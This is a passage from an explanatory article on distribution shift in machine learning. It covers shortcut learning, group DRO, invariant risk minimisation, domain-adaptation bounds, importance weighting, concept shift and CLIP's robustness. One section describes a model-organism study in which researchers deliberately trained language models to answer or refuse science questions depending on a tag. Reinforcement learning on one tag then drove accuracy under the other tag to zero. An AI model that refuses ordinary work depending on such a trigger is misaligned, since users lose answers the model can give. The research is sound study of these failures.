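| ERM, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Group DRO with early stopping had an average accuracy 1 to 4 points lower than standard ERM. The 6.7% for ERM on Waterbirds fits Feldman's argument that memorisation helps with rare subpopulations, though memorisation is a poor substitute for learning what a waterbird looks like.

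Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so the developer must already suspect the shortcut. It also protects only against new mixtures of the groups in the training data, so a filter balanced for spelling, for example, has no particular protection against QR codes.

### Features that work in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method for which Arjovsky and colleagues built the coloured digits, requires less knowledge of the shortcut. The developer divides the training data into groups, called environments, by where or when the data originated. IRM then looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

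Suppose the filter's mail comes from two years of equal volume. Spelling agrees with the label in 97% of one year's mail and 93% of the other's, or 95% overall, while the request agrees in 85% of each year's mail. Minimising the error in the worse year would still favour spelling, since 93% is higher than 85%. But IRM penalises reliance on spelling because its relationship to the label differs between the years.

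Its objective has two parts, a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w on top of it:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on Φ in every environment e

R_e is the expected loss in environment e. Since each candidate Φ would require solving a separate optimisation problem for every environment, Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

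minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ·‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² at w = 1 ]

Here Φ is the whole model, w is a number that multiplies its output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient term measures how much the loss in an environment would change if the model became slightly more or less confident. The right score for a spelling cue that is 95% reliable is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. In the year when the cue is 97% reliable, the right score is 3.48, so the loss would fall if w rose to 1.18. In the 93% year it is 2.59, and the loss would fall if w dropped to 0.88. The gradient is therefore nonzero in both years, and both add to the penalty. The request adds no penalty because w = 1 is right for it in both years.

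The method is supposed to find causes. In an example from the same paper, X₁ influences Y, and Y influences X₂. A regression on both variables gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in another, where the noise in X₁ and Y is larger. A regression on X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both environments. If X₂ is then set to a million, only the regression on X₁ alone still predicts Y.

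Comparing environments cannot expose a shortcut if the shortcut is equally strong in all of them, or if the developer has mixed the environments together. Arjovsky and colleagues give MNIST as an example of such mixing, because combining the writers discarded the information about which features were stable across groups of writers.

The penalty can also fail to make a model rely on the stable cue. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports such failures on variations of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour was the stable cue and the digit was not.

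### Changing the examples

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples without changing the objective. If the developer copies every message, correcting the spelling in the badly written ones and adding mistakes to the others, spelling agrees with the label in exactly half of the enlarged set. Spelling then no longer predicts the label, so the model has to use the request. Geirhos and colleagues did something similar for texture by repainting ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings. Networks trained on the repainted images relied more on shape.

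The developer has to know which changes leave the correct answer the same. Correcting the spelling in a scam message doesn't stop it being a scam, but replacing the address behind its link might.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness* (2025) compared 26 algorithms on eight datasets, training over 100,000 models. Some tests combined shifts, so that a shortcut stopped working and the inputs also came from a new source. Simple augmentations performed best overall. Combined shifts usually reduced performance more than single ones, and a model that performed better under one shift tended to perform better under others.

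### Why plain training was hard to beat

By 2020 there were many such methods, each with favourable results from its own experiments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on a common testbed, DomainBed, using seven datasets and three rules for choosing among trained models. When run carefully, ERM matched the state of the art across all the datasets. The selection rule matters because developers must choose settings, such as λ in IRM, without data from the distribution where the model will be used. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard an algorithm without a selection rule as incomplete.

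This result doesn't mean that plain training avoids shortcuts. Nagarajan and colleagues read it as a sign that nobody had yet found a substantial improvement. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the penalties interfere with fitting the training data, which lowers accuracy everywhere, and proposes applying them only as far as the training loss allows. The tests may also be misleading. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) argues that a good overall score can conceal poor accuracy on the variants where the shortcut fails.

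A more radical explanation is that the stable relation these methods look for may not exist among the features a model can observe. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) attributes the problem to hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the inputs and the answer. For instance, when a model predicts which American households receive food stamps, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who gets the stamps. If these policies differ between states, they can cause several types of shift at once.

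A small invented example shows how a hidden factor can mislead a model. In one state X takes the values 1, 2 and 3, and Y is 7, 8 and 9. In another X is 6, 7 and 8, and Y is 2, 3 and 4. Within each state Y rises by 1 when X does, but a straight line fitted to all six points falls by about 0.8 for each unit of X. Adding the state's average of X as a feature solves the problem, since Y = X + 10 − 2·(average of X) fits every point. The average helps because it carries information about the hidden factor, even though it does not cause Y. Reddy and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind in which plain regression learned the wrong direction and IRM and group DRO behaved similarly.

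They then trained models on eight real datasets, such as hospital readmissions and income, and tested them on places or groups absent from training. An earlier study by Nastl and Hardt had sorted the features by whether they plausibly cause the outcome.

| Accuracy on unseen environments | Causal features only | With arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees, plain training) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
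| Neural network, plain training | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Every method does worst with the strict causal set, which counts against the advice to use only known causes. But most of the improvement comes from adding features that may be causes themselves. Adding the remaining features raises the score by 0.3 points for XGBoost and 1.9 for IRM but lowers it for the other two methods, so the table is weak evidence that clearly non-causal features help. The results are also averages over five random choices of settings, which may be unfair to methods that need careful tuning.

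Reddy and colleagues take the presence of all four types of shift in the real data as a sign of hidden confounding, but other causes could produce the same mixture. Some of the estimates also look unreliable. For example, the estimate for concept shift in the food stamp data is 2.1, although a yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit of information.

The confounding account and the Waterbirds result are compatible. A non-causal feature helps in a new environment if it still indicates the hidden factor there, as a state's average income might. In Waterbirds, the experimenters created the link between waterbirds and water backgrounds, so nothing ensures that it holds in pictures from another source.

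### When the easy feature is partly right

Shortcuts by definition fail on some variants, but an easily learned feature can also reduce accuracy when it is a genuine sign of the answer. Oh and colleagues trained networks to detect prostate tumours in small image tiles from 14 patients. Each tissue section was imaged in ordinary colour after staining and in infrared, which records the tissue's chemistry in ten bands. The infrared images should have been more informative, yet networks trained on them were 76.4% accurate on new patients, compared with 83.9% for networks trained on the stained images. When another network translated the infrared images into artificial stained ones, accuracy rose to 83.2%, so the infrared images had contained the information needed to do better.

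The infrared networks had hardly learned to use spatial structure. Averaging each tile into a single spectrum lowered their performance by less than half a point, while doing the same to stained tiles lowered performance by over 20 points. Oh and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn easy patterns first. The spectrum alone could fit 82.6% of the training tiles, which left little pressure to learn the shapes of cells and glands. As a result, the networks missed small tumours, whose signal disappears in the average.

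The standard remedies helped little. Random changes to the colour bands added 3.3 points, IRM added 2.8, and the best reweighting method added 4.0, which still fell short of the networks trained on stained images. A method that suppresses the spectrum loses real evidence of cancer along with the misleading part. With 14 patients, the uncertainty is about 5 to 7 points either way, so these results can't reliably rank the remedies. The labels also came from stained images, which may have favoured the networks trained on those images. Oh and colleagues also mention a study with much denser labels, one for each pixel, in which spatial context did help infrared models.

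### Reinforcement learning and the formatting tag

Training determines how much weight a feature gets, and in a language model it can also determine which of several existing behaviours the feature triggers. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately faulty model to show this. Such a model is called a model organism, after the animals that biologists breed to study a disease.

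The researchers trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on multiple-choice science questions. Each question came in two versions that differed only in a tag at the start, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The training examples showed two policies, or ways of responding. The Alice policy answers correctly under tag A and refuses under tag B, and the Bob policy does the reverse. Every response begins with the policy's name, which identifies the policy that produced it. After this stage, the model used each name about half the time.

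The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. They used only questions with tag A and rewarded only correct answers, with no reward for either name. Accuracy under tag A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Accuracy on the same questions under tag B fell from 40% to zero. Training under tag B instead produced the opposite result.

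The proposed mechanism is that training selects among policies the model already has. Write the model's behaviour as a mixture

π(y|x) = Σ_i w_i·π_i(y|x)

in which policy i has the share w_i and earns an average reward r_i on the training tasks. If the shares come from adjustable scores through the usual softmax formula, gradient training changes each score at the rate

w_i·(r_i − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Let Alice and Bob each have a share of one half, and let Alice earn 0.6 under tag A and Bob nothing. The average is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Alice's share keeps growing towards 1. What either policy does under tag B appears nowhere in the calculation, and Alice refuses there.

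The effect also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. When the researchers replaced the tags with two question sets, one on reading comprehension and one on science, training on either still reduced accuracy on the other to zero. In a version with year tags, the policies answered questions tagged up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on questions tagged 2025 and then 2026 improved accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on questions tagged 2027 stayed at zero.

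Barzdukas and colleagues put the refusals into the model themselves, and say this setup may not closely resemble natural failures. The experiment shows that a model can lose accuracy without losing ability, since this model could answer the questions under either tag before reinforcement learning began. It is still unknown how often ordinary training leaves a model with such separate policies.

Milder losses occur without any such preparation. *R³L* (2026), a paper on a new reinforcement learning method, reports that training a small model on one set of mathematics problems with a standard method lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 66.5% to 47.4% with one answer format and from 73.8% to 57.6% with another. Training on GSM8K itself raised accuracy under both formats, so the loss came from the difference between the two sets of problems. The experiment doesn't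 show whether the model had switched to a different policy or had become worse at word problems.

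## What can be guaranteed when the distribution changes

A filter's score on held-out mail comes with a guarantee as long as new mail follows the same distribution. If the test set contains 10,000 randomly chosen messages, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, puts the filter's true error within 1.4 percentage points of the measured error with 95% confidence. The developer doesn't need to know how the filter works or what the mail contains to use this result. But *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that the inequality no longer applies when the test messages and later messages come from different distributions. Theorists have found guarantees that hold under some shifts, but each requires an assumption about how the two distributions are related.

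### The divergence bound

The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns yes-or-no classification by a rule h from some class H, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features:

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½·d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ

R_P(h) and R_Q(h) are the error rates of rule h under the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. The divergence d_HΔH compares the inputs under P and Q and ignores their labels. Any two rules in H disagree at some rate under P and some rate under Q, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those rates for any pair. The term λ is the lowest sum of errors under P and Q that any single rule in H achieves.

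The proof compares h with that best single rule, called h*. Wherever h is wrong under Q, either h* is also wrong or the two rules disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most the error of h* under Q plus the rate of disagreement under Q. The disagreement rate under Q exceeds the rate under P by at most half the divergence. Under P, the rules can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since the errors of h* under P and Q add up to λ.

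The spelling and request filters from the earlier example illustrate the bound. Suppose H contains only these two filters. The spelling filter is wrong on 5% of the old mail and 50% of the new, while the request filter is wrong on 15% of both. If their errors are independent, the filters disagree on 18.5% of the old mail and 50% of the new, so half the divergence is 31.5 points. The request filter has the lowest total error across the old and new mail, so λ is 30 points. The bound on the spelling filter's error on the new mail is therefore 5 + 31.5 + 30 = 66.5%, and its actual error is 50%. For the request filter, the bound is 76.5% and the actual error is 15%.

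Both bounds are correct but vacuous, meaning that they guarantee nothing better than the 50% error of a coin toss. They also rank the filters in the wrong order. The divergence and λ are the same for every rule in H, so the rule with the lowest training error always has the lowest bound, and here that rule is the shortcut.

### Why the bound is usually too loose

A developer can estimate a simpler version of the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the best classifier gets 45% of each set wrong, the sets are hard to tell apart, and half the divergence is 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.1. If it gets only 10% of each set wrong, half the divergence is 0.8, and the bound is vacuous even before the other terms are added. However, the classifier may be relying on a harmless difference, such as the courier's new logo.

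The estimate also tends to be too low, whereas a guarantee needs an upper limit. It ignores disagreements between pairs of rules, and finding the best classifier is computationally intractable in general, even among linear classifiers. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* offers fast tests for a narrower distance that concerns one fixed classifier.

Estimating the divergence from samples adds a further term to the bound:

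4·√((2D·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, and 1 − δ is the confidence. D is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that rules in H can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with 1,600 features has a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, the term comes to 9.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 98 million inputs from each distribution.

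Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory with a classifier that sorted Amazon reviews into favourable and unfavourable. They trained it on reviews of one type of product, such as books or electronics, and tested it on reviews of clothing. Even without the sampling term, the distance from books or DVDs to clothing was well above 0.5, so the bound gave no useful guarantee. The bound still worked as a guide, because the classifier tended to make more errors when it moved between product types that were easier to tell apart.

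The remaining term, λ, depends on the correct answers under Q. Suppose the courier's notices change from scams to genuine bills but still make up 20% of the mail, and nothing else changes. The inputs have the same distribution as before, so the divergence is zero. But every rule is wrong about each notice either before or after the change, so λ is at least 20 points, and no amount of unlabelled mail would reveal it. A developer with enough labelled new mail to estimate λ accurately would have little need for the old mail. For the reviews, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible, since words of praise are much the same for all products.

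This also limits methods that try to make old and new inputs look alike. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that reducing the divergence may not be enough if no rule has a low error on both distributions. Critics also consider λ itself loose, and *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) describes later bounds that replace it with an explicit measure of how the labels have changed.

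The theory also suggests when to discard old data. If old examples follow a somewhat different rule from new ones, no number of them can bring the error below a certain level. With values close to those in the review experiment, the bound is lowest without any old data once the developer has about 3,130 labelled new examples.

Breitholtz (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds for neural networks on image classification and found that all of them were also vacuous, in large part because of the sampling terms. Tying the bounds more closely to the trained network improved them greatly. Among the bounds compared that a developer could compute, the tightest used importance weighting. Rosenfeld and Garg, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, obtain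 a tighter bound from unlabelled test data, but it is guaranteed only if the data meet a condition (hence "almost" in the title).

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting makes old examples stand in for new ones by counting some of them more than others. It assumes covariate shift, so the correct answer for each input stays the same, and overlap, which means that every input that occurs under Q also occurs under P. Each example gets the weight

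w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are the input's probabilities under the two distributions. Since p(x)·w(x) = q(x), a weighted average over old examples has the same expected value as a plain average over new ones.

Suppose the mail consists of three variants, and the developer tests the filter on 1,000 messages from the training distribution.

| Variant | Training share | Deployment share | Weight | Correct in the test | Correct after weighting |
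|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 882 of 900 | 490 |
| Recent | 0.09 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 72 of 90 | 240 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 of 10 | 80 |

The plain accuracy is 95.8%. The weighted accuracy is 810 out of 1,000, or 81%, which is the filter's accuracy on the new mix if these ten rare messages are typical. But if the filter had classified one more of the ten correctly, the estimate would have been 83%.

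The effective sample size measures how much information remains when a few examples carry so much weight:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 5,278, so the 1,000 examples are equivalent to about 190 drawn directly from the new mail. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) expresses this as a fraction of the actual sample size, here 0.19, and relates it to how well a model trained on the weighted examples will generalise. The ten rare messages account for 4,000 of the 5,278 in the denominator. If the developer had collected 50 rare messages and 860 old ones instead, the effective sample size would have been about 480.

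Weighting cannot help if the training data has no examples of the rare variant to count more heavily. The other two variants make up 80% of the new mail and contribute 73 points to the overall accuracy. The total could then be anywhere from 73% to 93%, depending on how the filter handles the remaining 20%, which nobody has tested it on.

Capping the weights can steady the estimate. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) does this for shifts in which the weights have no upper limit. In the example, a cap of 5 raises the effective sample size to about 470, but the estimated accuracy becomes 88% instead of 81% because the rare variant now counts for too little.

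Weighting can also waste data. Suppose a new logo appears in 1% of the old mail and half of the new, and has no bearing on whether the filter is right. Correcting for it would reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 40 for no benefit. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) therefore computes the weights from learned features that are meant to keep what predicts the answer. It reports that ignoring a relevant shift biases the model, while weighting for an irrelevant one raises its expected error.

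### When more old data makes a model worse

Weights change how much an old example counts, but they don't correct its label. Under concept shift, that label may be wrong for the new distribution, and adding more such examples can make predictions worse. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, calculated when this happens in ridge regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small.

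In training, the correct coefficients form a vector β. In use, the features keep their distribution but the correct coefficients change to β′. Let κ be the length of β′ divided by the length of β, and θ the angle between them. The error is the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the expected correct answer. For features that all vary equally, and in units of the squared length of β, the two extremes are:

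error with no data = κ²

error with unlimited data = 1 − 2κ·cos θ + κ²

Without data, the penalty keeps every coefficient at zero, so the model always predicts zero. With unlimited data, the model learns β exactly, which is the wrong vector after the shift. Unlimited data gives better predictions than no data only if κ·cos θ is greater than 1/2.

Training lowers the error from 0.49 to 0.09 if all the coefficients shrink to 70% of their old size, but raises it from 0.16 to 0.36 if they shrink to 40%. If the coefficients keep their overall size but change direction, training raises the error once they turn by more than 60 degrees. If some features keep their effect while others lose all connection with the answer, more data raises the error once the features that still work carry less than half of the original signal.

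It may seem that a little data should help even in the 40% case, since a model that had learned 40% of each old coefficient would be exactly right. But coefficients learned from little data are also noisy. Let s be the average share of the old coefficients that the model has learned. With the penalty that works best on the training distribution, the error is

(s − 0.4)² + s·(1 − s) = 0.16 + 0.2·s

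where the first term is the systematic error and the second is the noise. At s = 0.4 the systematic error is zero, but the noise adds 0.24, which is already worse than the 0.16 without data. In general, the error is κ² + s·(1 − 2κ·cos θ), so it moves in one direction throughout, and the direction reverses exactly at κ·cos θ = 1/2. Noise in the training data affects how fast s grows but not where the boundary lies. The no-data model has learned nothing about the pattern. Under strong shift it wins because always predicting zero costs less than applying an outdated rule.

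When features vary by different amounts, the error on the shifted distribution can switch between falling and rising as training examples are added. A model learns the effects of high-variance features from few examples but needs many more to learn those of low-variance features. If the shift affects only the low-variance features, the error first falls and can then rise as the model learns relations that no longer hold. If the shift affects the high-variance features, the error can rise at first and fall later.

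To see whether the result holds beyond ridge regression, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, to solve regression problems from examples in its input. Each problem had 32 features and its own coefficients. In the test, the final question used different coefficients from the examples. The transformer's errors closely matched the theory. Although its parameters did not change during the test, more examples in its input improved its predictions under weak shift and worsened them under strong shift.

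A transformer's earlier training mattered when features had different variances and the shift affected the high-variance ones. A transformer trained on features with different variances acted as if it had rescaled them to equal variance, which spread the effect of the shift across all of them. One trained only on features with equal variance had a higher peak in its error than the theory predicts for ordinary ridge regression.

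Nguyen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on 10,000 to 60,000 images of digits or clothes. They split the test images into statistical components and shuffled the low-variance ones between images, so these no longer carried information about the label. When few components remained intact, classifiers trained on more images did worse than those trained on fewer. The exact formulas apply only to ridge regression with very many examples and features, and to a single abrupt change. Forecasting with them would also require knowing κ and θ, which depend on the new answers.

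### A shared feature instead of a small distance

Neither the divergence bound nor importance weighting gives a useful guarantee for the QR-code scam if the training data contains nothing like it, even though the sender's aim is familiar. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026) start from this kind of case. They allow P and Q to be far apart but assume that some unknown projection, a map from inputs to features, makes them similar. Their approach resembles invariant risk minimisation but needs only one training distribution.

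In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Bhattacharjee and colleagues set three conditions for the right map. It must keep everything in the old inputs that matters for their labels, place every new input close to some old one, and place an old and a new input close together only if the best label is the same for both. The learner starts with a set of candidate maps and must find one that meets these conditions. It can then classify new inputs by their nearest old examples, much like the exemplar filter.

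The amount of new data the search needs depends on how the wrong maps fail. Suppose one candidate map keeps only a message's wording and the other keeps only the action it requests. If wording alone can't separate fraud from honest mail in the old data, the developer can reject the wording map without any new data. If it can, but the new scams are worded unlike anything in the old mail, the developer can reject the wording map using unlabelled new messages. The developer needs labels when a new scam combines the wording of an old bank notice with the request of an old scam, because both maps then place it near stored examples, but in opposite classes. Twenty labelled messages may be enough, since the right map might classify 19 of them correctly and the wrong map only 1.

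For larger sets of candidate maps, the preprint proves that a sufficient number of labelled new examples is on the order of

(∂·log(n + ∂) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here n is the number of labelled old examples, ε is how far the error may exceed the lowest achievable one, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The distance dimension, ∂, measures how flexibly the candidate maps can rank distances between inputs. It is the VC dimension of all comparisons of the form "these two inputs are at least as far apart as those two". If each map selects 5 of 1,000 features, ∂ is at most about 50. For general linear maps on 1,000 features, the proven upper bound is a million, so the smaller bound depends on restricting the candidate maps.

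Halving ε requires about four times as many labels. A flexible classifier that learns from new data alone can need about 2,000 times as many to halve its excess error when inputs have ten dimensions. The shared-map assumption reduces the number of labels needed because they are used only to identify a map, while the answers come from the old examples. However, the formula omits a constant factor and holds only when n is large enough, without specifying how large. It therefore describes how the need for labels grows but can't be used to calculate how many a developer needs.

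### Why something has to stay fixed

All these guarantees depend on something that the shift doesn't change. Importance weighting requires the correct answer to each input to stay the same, and a divergence bound is useful only if one rule works both before and after the shift. Bhattacharjee and colleagues need a map that groups old and new inputs with the same answer. Montasser, Shao and Abbe, in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, assume that transformations from some class turn one distribution into the other, as rotation might turn upright digits into tilted ones.

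An assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a message unlike any in the training data could be either fraudulent or genuine. The labelled old mail and the unlabelled new mail are the same in both cases, so the filter gives the same verdict and is wrong in one of them. A guarantee for that message must therefore rule out one of the cases beforehand. The preprint of *Beyond Discrepancy* proves a version of this even for learners that may rely on a shared map. If the unlabelled data do not rule out a wrong map, then for any learner, some labelling of the new inputs satisfies the assumption and still makes the learner fail.

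Estimating the filter's error from fresh labels requires a much weaker assumption. If people label 1,000 randomly chosen messages from this month's mail, Hoeffding's inequality gives the filter's error rate on that mail to within 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever has changed since training. Applying this estimate to next month's mail assumes that the distribution does not change again.

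## How the range of training data affects accuracy on shifted images and tasks

The theoretical bounds allow almost any accuracy on new data, but measured accuracies are much more regular. When researchers run many image classifiers on an original test and a shifted one, a model's original score often predicts its shifted score quite precisely. Models trained on a wider range of images can score higher on the shifted test than predicted. They may have learned something more general, or they may only have seen images like those in the shifted test. Several experiments have tried to distinguish between these explanations.

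### How researchers build shifted tests

Most shifted tests keep the classes of a well-known dataset and change something else about the images. The dataset is usually ImageNet or CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Other tests come from practical uses, where the shift may be a new hospital or camera.

| Test | What differs from the original |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, CIFAR-10.1 | New images, collected by nearly the same procedure |
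| CIFAR-10-C | The original test images with one of 19 corruptions, such as fog or noise |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black and white sketches |
| ImageNet-R | Art, patterns and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions, with varied backgrounds and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-A | Natural images that one network, a ResNet-50, got wrong |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue samples from a hospital absent from training |
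| iWildCam | Animal photographs from cameras absent from training |
| FMoW | Satellite images from 2016–2018, after training on images from 2002–2013 |

A sketch of a dog still shows a dog, so these are mostly covariate shifts. ImageNet-A is unusual because it consists of images that a particular network had failed on, so a model's score on it depends partly on how similar the model is to that network.

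Most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a close copy of the original dataset, while people can do equally well on both (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*).

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on a shifted test against its accuracy on the original. For many pairs of tests, the points lay almost exactly on a line. R², a measure of fit that is 1 when all points lie on the line, was 0.996 for ImageNet-V2, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with added fog and 0.984 for the satellite images.

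The line is straight only after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted test) = a·Φ⁻¹(accuracy on original test) + b

Here Φ⁻¹, the probit function, is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the step from 98% to 99% is larger than the step from 50% to 51%. If a = 1 and b = −0.4, a model with 75% accuracy on the original test gets 61% on the shifted one, and a model with 95% gets 89%. The more accurate model loses fewer points even though both lie on the same line.

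On CIFAR-10, the same line related original accuracy to shifted accuracy for both deep networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. A model trained on a random 1% of the images was much less accurate on both tests but still fell on the line. More data from the same source therefore helps on the shifted test only as far as it helps on the original one.

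The pattern has exceptions. On the tissue samples of Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. The spread remained after averaging over ten training runs, but strong data augmentation reduced it, which fits the view that much of the shift comes from differences in staining and imaging. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations when they added Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 images. On iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on animal photographs, which fitted their own line poorly (R² = 0.536).

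Sometimes models with higher accuracy on the original test have lower accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows this with coloured digits like those in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, varying how many of the training labels are wrong. When few labels were wrong, models that did better on the original test also did better on the shifted one, but when many were wrong, they did worse. The same reversal appeared in satellite images with wrong labels, but it went away when training stopped before the models had fitted every example. When the reversal occurs, a developer who picks the model with the best original score could be picking the worst one for the new data.

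Developers can check for such trouble without labels for the new data by measuring how often two models agree, meaning that they give the same answer, right or wrong. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where accuracies lie on a line, the rates of agreement between models also lie on one, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer could therefore estimate the line from unlabelled new mail and use it to predict a filter's likely accuracy. On Camelyon17 and the version of iWildCam in that study, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line, so the poor fit would have been a warning. Like any estimate made without labels, agreement can't reveal a concept shift in which the inputs stay the same, as with the courier's genuine bills.

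### Measuring distance from the line

If higher accuracy on the original test usually brings higher accuracy on the shifted one, a good shifted score may mean only that the model is good in general. Rohan Taori and colleagues therefore proposed in 2020 to measure effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what the line predicts:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_original(f))

The function β is the line fitted to ordinary models, usually those trained on ImageNet. If a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet gets 69% on ImageNet-V2, where the line predicts 63%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

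A model's effective robustness can also rise when the model gets worse. If an ordinary model scores 75% on the original test and 63% on the shifted one, replacing half its answers with random guesses lowers those scores to about 37.5% and 31.5%. If the line has a slope of 1 on the probit scale, it predicts a shifted score of only 25.4% for a model with 37.5% on the original test, so the worsened model has an effective robustness of about 6 points. When Fang and colleagues varied the wording of class descriptions, some wordings raised effective robustness, but no more than mixing in random guesses would have. A fair comparison therefore needs models with similar accuracy on the original test.

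### Why CLIP was more robust

By 2021, years of work on training methods had produced almost no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. OpenAI then released CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Its accuracy was only about 6 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet.

CLIP has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training with a contrastive loss moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the text whose vector is closest to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples from the test's own training set.

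CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes. They ruled out the number of images because, in earlier experiments, training on random subsets had moved models along the line but not off it.

To test the effect of captions, researchers found the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one model on these images with the text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. On most of the shifted tests, the two models had roughly the same accuracy for a given accuracy on standard images, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted images beyond what accuracy on standard images predicts.

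The next experiment used almost no language. The researchers trained a network on only the images from 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, then gave it class labels found by searching the captions for class names. The search produced usable labels for only 11% of the images. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection. Both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

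The last two possible explanations for CLIP's robustness were the contrastive loss and the texts used for classification. Several contrastive methods gave little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet, and changing the texts affected robustness only through lower accuracy. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let developers use varied web images without having people label them.

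This is strong evidence against the other four explanations, but it does not show which property of the distribution helps. The Flickr collection and ImageNet differ in many ways, and the experiments did not vary diversity alone.

### Removing near matches and removing a whole style

The web contains many sketches, so a test that is out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet may not be for CLIP, which was trained on web images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched for test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. Accuracy also rose with similarity to the training images, much as the exemplar model would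 predict. A model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no close match in its training data and up to 69% of those with duplicates.

The researchers then removed LAION's advantage in similarity to the test sketches. They started with a version of LAION without duplicates, about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training images. For each sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar still, about 8.3 million in total.

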